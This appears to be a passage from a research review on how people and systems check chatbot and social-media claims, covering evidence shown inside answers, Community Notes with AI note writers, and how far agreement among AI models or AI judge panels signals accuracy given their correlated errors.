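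### Evidence inside the answer

Developers can make checking worthwhile more often by making it quicker. If the chatbot showed the relevant sentence from the recipe under the baking time, the baker could compare the two in ten seconds. That is less than the expected saving of 0.3 minutes (18 seconds), so even the biscuits would be worth checking. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar. They preferred short excerpts to bare links, and they preferred evidence to open within the answer rather than in a separate pop-up window.

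Some evidence suggests that such designs work. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which people engaged more with sources when they could open the evidence from a dropdown button in the answer. Ding and colleagues found that 58% of people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw a single citation. Part of that increase may be accidental, because a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five citation numbers than over a single one. Kim and colleagues found that people clicked sources slightly less often when there was an explanation. They suggest placing sources above the explanation, but did not test this.

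*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law and Li, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. It tests a chatbot that analyses records of what visitors click on a website and links each claim to the steps and results that produced it. In two experiments with 90 people each, correct claims seemed more accurate with these links than with no explanation. Incorrect claims seemed less accurate with the links than with either no explanation or the computer code behind the claims. However, the links led to the chatbot's own analysis, and a web page that someone else wrote for another purpose may be harder to compare with a claim. The experiments also measured how accurate the claims seemed, not what people would do about them.

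Researchers would have to test evidence inside the answer in a working chatbot to find out whether it improves decisions. They would randomly assign people to see answers with no sources, ordinary links or excerpts under each claim. Everyone would then make a choice based on the answer and earn money for choosing correctly, which would give them a reason to spend time checking. The main results would be how often each group acted on right answers and on wrong ones, and how much time they spent. Some questions should have higher rewards than others, to show whether people check more when they can earn more.

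The researchers would also need to record checks made outside the chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could use search engines and other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which page they had open during the experiment. They could see the list and remove any pages they wanted to keep private.

The experiment would have to be large, because good chatbots make few mistakes. To detect a fall from 70% to 65% in the share of wrong answers people accept, each group would need to see about 1,400 wrong answers. If one answer in ten were wrong, that would mean about 14,000 answers per group, and more if each person answered several questions. A company with many users could run an experiment of this size. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a *Washington Post* experiment from late 2024 with 37,561 readers. They saw either ordinary search results or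 the same results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

Researchers could use invented elections and fictional patients, since it would be unethical to give real voters false deadlines or real patients false doses. They could also study the mistakes a chatbot already makes on harmless questions, and correct those mistakes as soon as people had chosen.

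## Does approval by human raters track accuracy, and does it arrive when needed?

Few readers open a source, so a group that checks claims for everyone could protect many more of them. Community Notes is the best place to test this, because X publishes the notes and their ratings. But contributors rate whether a note is helpful, not whether it is accurate. They could rate a false note as helpful because it is polite and has an impressive link, or a correct note as unhelpful because the post is an obvious joke. Even an accurate note about a registration deadline is useful only if it appears before the voter acts on the wrong date.

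### How often approval goes with accuracy

Few studies have compared notes with an independent standard. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites one in which medical professionals examined 205 notes about COVID-19 and judged 97% of them accurate. That rate is high, but it covers only one subject, which has plenty of authoritative sources. It also doesn't measure how many accurate notes raters failed to approve.

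The evidence about politics is more indirect. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which small groups with an even political mix judged disputed political stories about as well as professionals. On X, people choose what to rate rather than being assembled into a balanced group for each note, and according to Laprevotte they disproportionately rate content they disagree with.

*Fact-check?* (2026) covers a broader range of claims but uses a weaker standard of truth. It relies on the verdicts of X's chatbot Grok to sort 19,042 posts that users had asked about into true and false.

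| | Posts Grok judged false | Posts Grok judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a proposed note that called them misleading | 25.4% | 10.0% |
| Share of those posts on which X showed such a note | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| Share of all posts on which X showed such a note | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| Median number of ratings for these notes | 45 | 79 |
| "Helpful" share of the ratings | 54.7% | 47.8% |

Posts that Grok judged false were more than four times as likely to get a public note as posts it judged true. Writers contributed more to this difference than raters. They were 2.5 times as likely to propose a note on a post judged false, and X was then 1.8 times as likely to show one. Some notes on posts judged true were also reasonable. Of those that X showed, 37.4% addressed the post's framing, missing context, outdated information or minor details rather than its central claim.

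Approval therefore seems to be some evidence of accuracy. But Grok can be wrong, and it also drafts many notes, so its verdicts and the notes may contain the same mistakes. The lack of a note is weak evidence that a post is true, because 93% of the posts Grok judged false had no public note calling them misleading.

Raters respond to sources. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study in which a link to an outside source multiplied the odds of a "helpful" judgment by 2.33, while links to highly partisan sites made notes less popular. This preference is sensible, but a rater who doesn't open the link can't know whether the page supports the note.

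### A field test of AI notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Both had worked on the original proposal to let AI models write notes. In their system, Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note. It declined to write one for 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 6.9% because there was too little evidence.

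The AI writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but this gap could reflect the AI notes' late arrival rather than their quality. People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, while AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI one. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and X's scoring formula holds back notes with few ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22. Contributors' votes left 1.1% of AI notes rated not helpful, compared with 4.1% of human notes.

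To reduce this problem, Li and Bakker analysed individual ratings on X's scale from 0 to 1. They adjusted for how generous each rater was and for differences between notes. Their model implies these average ratings:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

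Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes earned better ratings across the political spectrum. The averages fit this, but the advantage among right-leaning raters is small enough to be due to chance. In a version of the model that uses each rater's exact viewpoint factor, the advantage disappears at about 0.55 on the right and about −1 on the left. A note needs approval from both sides, so its ratings from the less favorable side matter more than its overall average.

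Li and Bakker also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only contributors who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The AI writer's advantage is probably real, but people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71.0% of the time. They preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

Contributors can also tick reasons for their ratings. Of those who found a note at least somewhat helpful, 58.2% credited AI notes with good sources, compared with 51.2% for human notes. Critics called AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15.4% versus 22.3%), but more often thought the post needed no note (36.6% versus 25.7%). The latter objection often arose when the AI writer took a joke or an opinion literally.

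Critics chose "incorrect", the reason closest to accuracy, for 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI notes therefore seem to have been rated higher for their sourcing and tone, with no clear advantage in how correct people thought they were. Their ratings advantage was also largest on health, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where good sources are easy to find, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. The study did not check whether any of the notes were right.

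### Seven months of ratings

The R Street Institute's results were more favorable to AI writers. From September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of all AI notes and 8.9% of all human notes. This comparison includes human notes on any subject, even those on posts that hardly anyone saw. Li and Bakker compared notes on posts that users had already flagged, which probably explains why human writers did so much better in their study.

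R Street also wanted to avoid counting a note as a failure when too few people had rated it. It therefore used a measure that leaves out undecided notes:

verdict success rate = notes rated helpful ÷ (notes rated helpful + notes rated not helpful)

AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. Combined with the share of each that was shown, these scores imply that only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a verdict. Many of the others had too few ratings, but some had plenty and remained undecided because the raters disagreed. The score excludes both groups, even though approval is most likely to differ from accuracy when raters disagree. A writer could therefore have a perfect score even if raters never reached a verdict on its accurate notes about elections.

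The measure is more useful for judging how well the system uses its volunteers' time. AI writers needed 304 ratings for each note shown, compared with 908 for human writers. R Street estimates that the AI notes might save between $577,000 and $3.4 million in professional fact-checking labor, but that estimate makes sense only if an approved note is as good as a professional check.

### The Los Angeles vote count

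On the night of June 3, 2026, the day after the Los Angeles mayoral primary, an automated Associated Press feed loaded a batch of votes in two steps. The first contained about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass. Sixty seconds later, the feed added the votes for another group, including 21,870 for the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt, more than Bass received. Someone took a screenshot between the two steps, and posts soon claimed that Pratt had won none of the 24,000 votes.

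*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) found 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, citing evidence such as the county's official results. X showed none of them. Nearly all had received enough ratings but remained deadlocked. There was little doubt about the evidence, since even the Trump administration's prosecutor in Los Angeles had reviewed the county's records and called the claim false.

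Eight other notes defended the false claim, and X did not show those either. In its first version of a Collaborative Note, Grok wrongly confirmed that results had shown a batch with no new votes for Pratt. Such a batch appeared in the screenshot but not in the actual count. Raters did not approve that version. The rule kept both the false notes and every accurate one from the public.

DiResta, who has studied election rumors for several cycles, thinks Community Notes works very well against scams, miracle cures and videos taken out of context, because no political party has a stake in them. When one side badly wants to believe a claim, its members can prevent agreement on the correction. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) draws a similar conclusion from 1.9 million notes, 135 million ratings and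 data on political positions in 13 countries.

Published notes can later lose raters' approval and disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) links these disappearances to polarized ratings that arrive after a note is displayed. Rerunning X's scoring without those ratings substantially raised the lost notes' helpfulness scores.

Defenders can answer that this drawback is necessary for legitimacy. People who distrust officials and journalists would probably dismiss a correction that either group imposed, but might listen to one that their own side had approved. DiResta supports Community Notes partly for this reason. Laprevotte also cites evidence that people find notes more trustworthy than bare misinformation warnings, largely because notes explain what is misleading. Both are good reasons to value the notes that appear, but the Pratt posts had no approved note for distrustful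 readers to consider.

An unapproved note can also do harm. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that was later deleted.

### Facts that an AI writer cannot reach

Before the November midterms, DiResta built an AI writer to correct election rumors on X. It looks for users' requests for notes about American elections, gathers evidence and drafts a correction. Several models check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before contributors see it.

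*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) explains that official facts were often surprisingly hard for the AI writer to get. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and social networks often do too. An official may explain an incident in a Facebook post that any voter can read but the AI writer can't. The AI writer has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the explanation on a site it can open. Paid access to X's data would help with posts there, but volunteers would have to pay for it.

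A voter can open the election office's page, but an AI writer may be unable to read it and have to cite a newspaper's account instead, which could be old or slightly wrong. This weakens the case for sending people to the office responsible for the facts. Election offices could fix much of this problem by letting AI software read their pages about deadlines and voting rules.

New rumors are harder to address because the facts may not be online yet. If a video seems to show an election worker destroying ballots, someone has to ask the local office what happened, and on election day its staff are busy running the election. DiResta points out that in 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ran a rumor-control website that quickly addressed such claims. An AI writer can summarize a page like that in minutes, but it can't do much until someone has investigated.

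### Notes that arrive late

Laprevotte puts the average delay between a post and its public note at 26 hours. R Street found that both AI and human notes took a median of about six hours to reach a verdict. The figures are compatible because R Street appears to count from when someone submits the note, and a few very slow notes can raise an average far above the median.

Earlier studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes on X became visible after roughly 80% of a post's engagement had already taken place. Once visible, they reduced resharing by 45–62%. If reshares follow the same timing as other engagement, a note would prevent about half of the last fifth, or 9–12% of all the reshares the post would have had. This reduction is worthwhile, but it applies only to posts with a public note, and X never shows a note on 91% of posts that have at least one proposed.

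The delay matters most in a crisis. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites the British think tank Demos, which found that users saw few notes during the UK riots in the summer of 2024. Similarly, a note correcting a false registration deadline is too late to help if it appears the day after the real deadline.

Late notes should be compared with professional fact-checks, which can be even later. During the 2022 midterms, according to research that Laprevotte cites, the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared. X could also publish some notes sooner. Among older notes with good ratings but too few of them, 44% received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day, so waiting longer was pointless.

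Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a test on 857,256 past notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not shown. A broader sample of raters found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's own rule had published. But when both rules published a note, the new rule did so a median of only 0.9 hours sooner, and the test again measured helpfulness instead of accuracy.

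### Meta's notes and professional fact-checkers

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking program in the United States and introduce its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. By September 2026, Meta counted more than 50,000 notes and 1.4 million contributors, and said more than 200 million Americans had seen a note in July.

Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content in the European Union that carried fact-checking labels in 2025. The numbers measure different things, because Meta's software can label every copy it finds of a claim that a professional has debunked, while each copy of a post needs its own note and its own ratings. Most of the gap therefore reflects automatic matching rather than the amount of checking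 people do. The matching still matters to readers, because someone who sees the fiftieth copy of a false deadline needs a label on that copy. When fact-checkers rated a post false, the rating could also limit how far the post spread, whereas a note does not.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found corrective notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. Meta replied that it now puts notes on twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checking program labelled, and that its system is much newer than X's. Both sides can be right, because contributors may choose different posts from those AFP checks. The 3% is therefore good evidence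 that notes have not replaced the fact-checkers' work, though it does not measure Meta's overall coverage.

The November midterms were the first nationwide American vote since the change. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 public notes from the month before the vote and used an AI model to sort them by subject. About a quarter were about American politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not let professional fact-checkers flag under the old program. But contributors also approved many notes that added unnecessary context or an opinion and checked no fact.

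Meta is now testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board's *Statement on Meta's Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026) urges the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. The Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, argues that the two serve different purposes and that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. It had already warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March, that delays and the small number of published notes raised "serious doubts" about how well notes could deal with harmful misinformation.

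*Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) found links to certified fact-checkers in only 3.2% of notes on X. In most languages, raters approved these notes at least as often as others. In Japanese, they found 25% of them helpful, compared with 12% of all notes. Writers may rely on fact-checkers more than the 3.2% figure suggests, since they can learn about a false claim from a fact-checker and then cite the original evidence.

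Meta formally replied to the March opinion in June, in *Community Notes PAO*. It partly accepted the Board's request for regular reports on how it chooses countries, and called notes "separate from, and not a replacement for our content moderation". Content moderation here means removing posts that break Meta's rules, so Meta was not promising to keep the fact-checkers. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that in September Meta said it hoped notes would end the need for the fact-checking program in those countries, but gave no timeline. The Board was still waiting for the first report on how Meta chooses countries.

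### Who writes the notes, and who can block them

A system that relies on variety is weaker if a few accounts write most of the notes. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes that X showed in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator, a publication about online deception, described their operators as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. But in October, DiResta reported that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. This fits the figures from Miller and colleagues, whose own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June.

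Human note writing was already concentrated in 2024, when the top 1% of writers produced almost a third of helpful notes and the top 7.5% produced half, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. But those writers were independent of X. The company now supplies about half of the public notes, and it also chooses the posts offered to AI writers and runs the scoring. Its owner, Elon Musk, boosted accounts that spread the claim about Pratt's votes, so outsiders have good reason to watch which subjects X's own writers do not cover.

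X says contributors still decide. Keith Coleman, who runs the product, told Indicator that the growing number of public AI notes shows people value them. Miller and colleagues call human contributors the "ultimate authority" over what appears. This is a fair reply to the worry that X could publish whatever its AI writers produce, but raters can approve only the corrections that people or AI writers propose.

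A small minority of raters also gives a disproportionately large share of the ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), which uses public records for 2021 to 2025. People who want to hide a note can exploit this, because they only have to prevent agreement.

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of such an operation. During the 2024 British election, five accounts repeatedly wrote that posts by Conservative politicians needed no note, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. An unusually high share of the notes on 84 posts later stopped being shown publicly. Indicator could not determine who ran the accounts, and some of their objections were justified. The timing doesn't prove that their votes removed the notes, since other partisans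 may have voted the same way independently.

Indicator and Laprevotte both cite a simulation in which a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress the notes it targeted. Five accounts would make up 10% of the raters on a note with 50 ratings, so a group that small might succeed. Coordinated raters can also pretend to disagree on other notes, so that their later agreement looks like agreement between opposing camps.

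### Data that would settle the question

Nobody has yet measured whether raters' approval indicates accuracy on politically divisive subjects. X already publishes almost all the data needed to find out, but not an independent judgment of whether each note is accurate.

Researchers could sample 400 notes that X showed, 400 that raters rejected, and 400 that stayed undecided despite at least 50 ratings. They should start with claims that an official record can settle, such as vote counts, court rulings and registration deadlines. Two checkers with opposing politics would compare each note with the record without seeing the note's ratings, and a third would resolve disagreements. With 400 notes per group, the margin of error for each group would be at most five percentage points.

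If 95% of the shown notes were accurate but only half of the deadlocked ones were, approval would be a good guide to accuracy even on divisive subjects. If both groups were 95% accurate, approval would show which notes people could agree on but would not help identify the accurate ones. The Los Angeles case resembles the second possibility, but DiResta chose it because the system had failed.

To measure how late notes arrive, researchers would also need the number of views each post received before and after its note appeared. Meta would have to release much more, because its public page links to about 40 approved notes from the previous day. Without the rejected and undecided notes, nobody outside Meta can tell how many accurate corrections its users never saw. The company told the Oversight Board that it planned to publish data comparable to X's.

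## Does agreement among AI models show that an answer is right?

There are too few people to check everything that AI models write, so developers often have other models do it. DiResta's AI writer uses several models to check one another's work, and most of the citation audits relied on an AI judge. A reader can do something similar by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question and trusting an answer that all three give. The more often the models make the same mistake, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the answer is right.

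### The case for a vote

The case for voting rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. For example, if three independent checkers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such checkers, the majority is right 98.0% of the time.

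Unanimous answers are even more reliable than the three-way vote. All three checkers are right 51.2% of the time and wrong 0.8% of the time, so when they agree they are right 98.5% of the time (51.2 ÷ 52.0). A reader who accepted only unanimous answers would need another source for about half of the questions, but could be confident about the rest.

Now suppose that an outdated web page misleads all three checkers on one question in ten. They still err independently on the other questions, and each is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority does only slightly worse than before and is right 86.9% of the time. But unanimous answers are now wrong 13.8% of the time, up from 1.5%. The shared mistake does the most damage when all three checkers agree, which is when their answer looks most convincing. Something similar may have happened with Arizona's ballot signatures, where five of six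 models gave the old deadline at least once.

### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for cases in which two checkers both accept the same false claim. Its rate follows from three numbers:

false agreement = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

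Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker wrongly accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation of their errors. If *ρ* is zero, a mistake by one checker makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and the formula reduces to *p*₁ × *p*₂. If *ρ* is positive, the checkers tend to wrongly accept the same claims.

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ* = 0.3, both accept 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2.5%.

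| Correlation of errors (*ρ*) | False claims that both accept | Share of the better checker's mistakes that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5.0% | 0% |

Each checker's accuracy is the same in every row, so a developer who knew only the two error rates could misjudge the rate of false agreement by a factor of ten.

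### Models often choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. A second comparison used 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

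Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance. The figures therefore don't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same text. But the cause matters little to a reader who sees two chatbots give the same wrong answer.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain. Shared mistakes also distort scores when one AI model judges another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with the grading model counted as correct.

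### Mixing model families

Users can choose checkers from different developers to try to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 downloadable models from five families, such as Llama and Qwen, on true and false claims from five datasets. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer "yes" too readily, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average. Independent errors at the same rates would have produced 9.3%, so correlation added 4 percentage points.

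To compare families, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that judge whether a claim is true from a model's internal signals instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement was slightly higher for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (8.4%). This is partly because two of the families each contained only one model, which was rather inaccurate and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without those two models, mixing families lowered false agreement by 0.9 percentage points with one kind of probe and not at all with the other.

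The formula shows why the gain is small. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, lowering *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping *ρ* at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. A developer who swaps an accurate checker for a weaker one from another company may therefore increase false agreement. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes more sense to measure a particular pair than to rely on company names. Results for written answers could differ from those for probes.

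### Nine judges worth about two votes

Developers often use panels of AI judges to grade other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the label that most of them chose counted as correct.

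Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The nine judges on this panel provide 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. By the same formula, adding more judges with this correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike and lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9.

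The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. The expected error rate for independent judges in such cases was 0.02%.

Human panels of ten did better, at an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but this comparison favors people because the answer key was the majority opinion of the same people. Any mistake most of them shared would have counted as correct. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous, but on the 179 clearest, where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the AI panel still had only 2.7 effective votes.

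### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The models shared mistakes, and weaker models could also outvote the best one, since individual scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The majority vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, but the majority of 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

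At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues infer that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote is wrong. This figure is weak evidence for that, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

Some questions were hard for reasons that adding another model could not fix. Two depended on a government resolution that the researchers had not supplied, and another had an option that gave the same figure as both "thirty percent" and "10%".

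### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models got 17 of the problems (5.2%) wrong. Voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, could not have solved those 17.

The correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2.3%. Pairwise correlations aren't enough to calculate how often all the models in a group will be wrong on the same question. Out of four questions, checker A misses 1 and 2, and checker B misses 1 and 3. If checker C misses 2 and 3, every pair shares exactly one mistake, but at least one checker is right on every question. If C misses 1 and 4 instead, every pair still shares exactly one mistake, but all three miss question 1. Developers therefore have to test the whole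 panel to find out how often all its members fail together.

Multiple-choice tests can hide these shared failures, because with enough models one will usually pick the right option by luck. Chen used 79 difficult science questions that at least one model had answered correctly when given options. When the options were removed, every model was wrong on 10 of them. People usually ask chatbots questions without options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all the models fail together. Both counts of questions that every model got wrong are small, though, and the true rate for the mathematics problems could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

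### When pooling works

Other results from 2026 are more favorable. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) tested 11 models on sorting texts into categories, such as news stories by topic and film reviews by whether they were positive. The models' combined vote came close to the human labels and ranked between second and fourth against the individual models. On encyclopedia entries it scored 98.5%, just behind the best model's 98.7%.

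A vote is useful here because nobody knows in advance which model will be best. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate on news topics, at 91.3%. On encyclopedia entries it agreed with the vote 89.7% of the time, so it was right on at most about 91% of them. Someone who chose it for its accuracy on news would have done much worse on encyclopedia entries than someone who took a vote.

The study also shows that a model's agreement with the vote is a poor measure of its accuracy. On news topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate of the 11 models but ranked tenth for agreement. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked first for agreement but sixth for accuracy.

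If a developer has enough questions with known answers, they can replace the vote with software that learns when to trust each model. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained such a combiner on three small models' answers to questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Its inputs included how similar the answers were, how confident each model was, and how well each had done on that kind of question. The combiner was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for the vote. It can choose a correct answer that only a minority of the models gave, but it may do less well on questions unlike those it was trained on. Kallem also reports taking 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which was published with 817, so that detail needs checking.

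| Test | Average single model | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, nine models (Kohli) | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Colombian law, 15 models (Manrique and colleagues) | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| News topics, 11 models (de-Marcos and colleagues) | 86.3% | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| Four mixed tests, three models (Kallem) | 45.0% | 52.2% | 55.6% |

In all four rows, the vote is better than a model picked at random, but it never clearly beats the best one. A vote is more likely to beat the best model when its members are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the single best model. The mixed group's vote was right more often, by 2.7 percentage points on average, and was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. When Chen combined models without matching their accuracy,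 votes of three were usually less accurate than the best of the three models.

Forecasting offers some further support. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of events such as a government shutdown. On 94 questions whose outcomes came after the models' training data ended, a method that combined the models' forecasts using learned weights did better than every individual model and a simple average. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others' than to the most accurate models, although with only 15 models this pattern could be chance.

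The learned weights improved on a poor baseline. Douven scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The simple average of the models scored 0.313, worse than always saying 50%, and the best combiner scored 0.241. A human prediction market did far better, even when Douven used its prices from the time the models' training data ended.

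Agreement can also help people decide what to check. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when any of them disagreed. If people had checked only the disputed sentence pairs, two thirds of the total, and settled every one correctly, accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 97%. They would have missed the 29 pairs that all nine judges got wrong.

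### Finding shared errors without an answer key

A developer usually can't calculate false agreement for new questions, because nobody yet knows which answers are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that can still find some shared errors. They pair each claim with its opposite, so exactly one of the two is true, and ask each checker about both separately. The table adapts one of their examples.

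| What both checkers accept | What has happened | What the test detects |
|---|---|---|
| Both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 | Both have accepted the same false claim | A certain shared error |
| Only that 61 is less than 72 | Both are right | Nothing |
| Only that 61 is more than 72 | Both are wrong in the same way | Nothing |

Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they both accept the true claim as well in 6 of those 10, the test proves that false agreement is at least 6%. It misses the other four errors because two checkers that are consistently wrong look just like two that are consistently right. Telling these cases apart requires outside information about which claims are true.

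On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their written answers were false. Without an answer key, the test could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. A high result is therefore a good reason to distrust a pair of checkers, but a low result is only weak evidence that they are reliable. A model trained to avoid contradicting itself would do well on the test even if it were often wrong.

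The pairs also need careful wording. "Voters can register online" and "Voters can register by mail" may both be true, and the test would then count two correct answers as an error.

### Models that discuss the question first

Some systems let AI models discuss a question before they settle on an answer. The models' final agreement is then weaker evidence than if they had answered separately, because one model's mistake can spread to the others.

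Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their stated confidence in a claim after seeing another model's opinion. Over 73,080 exchanges, the models often did not move partway toward the other opinion, with some moving past it and others moving away from it.

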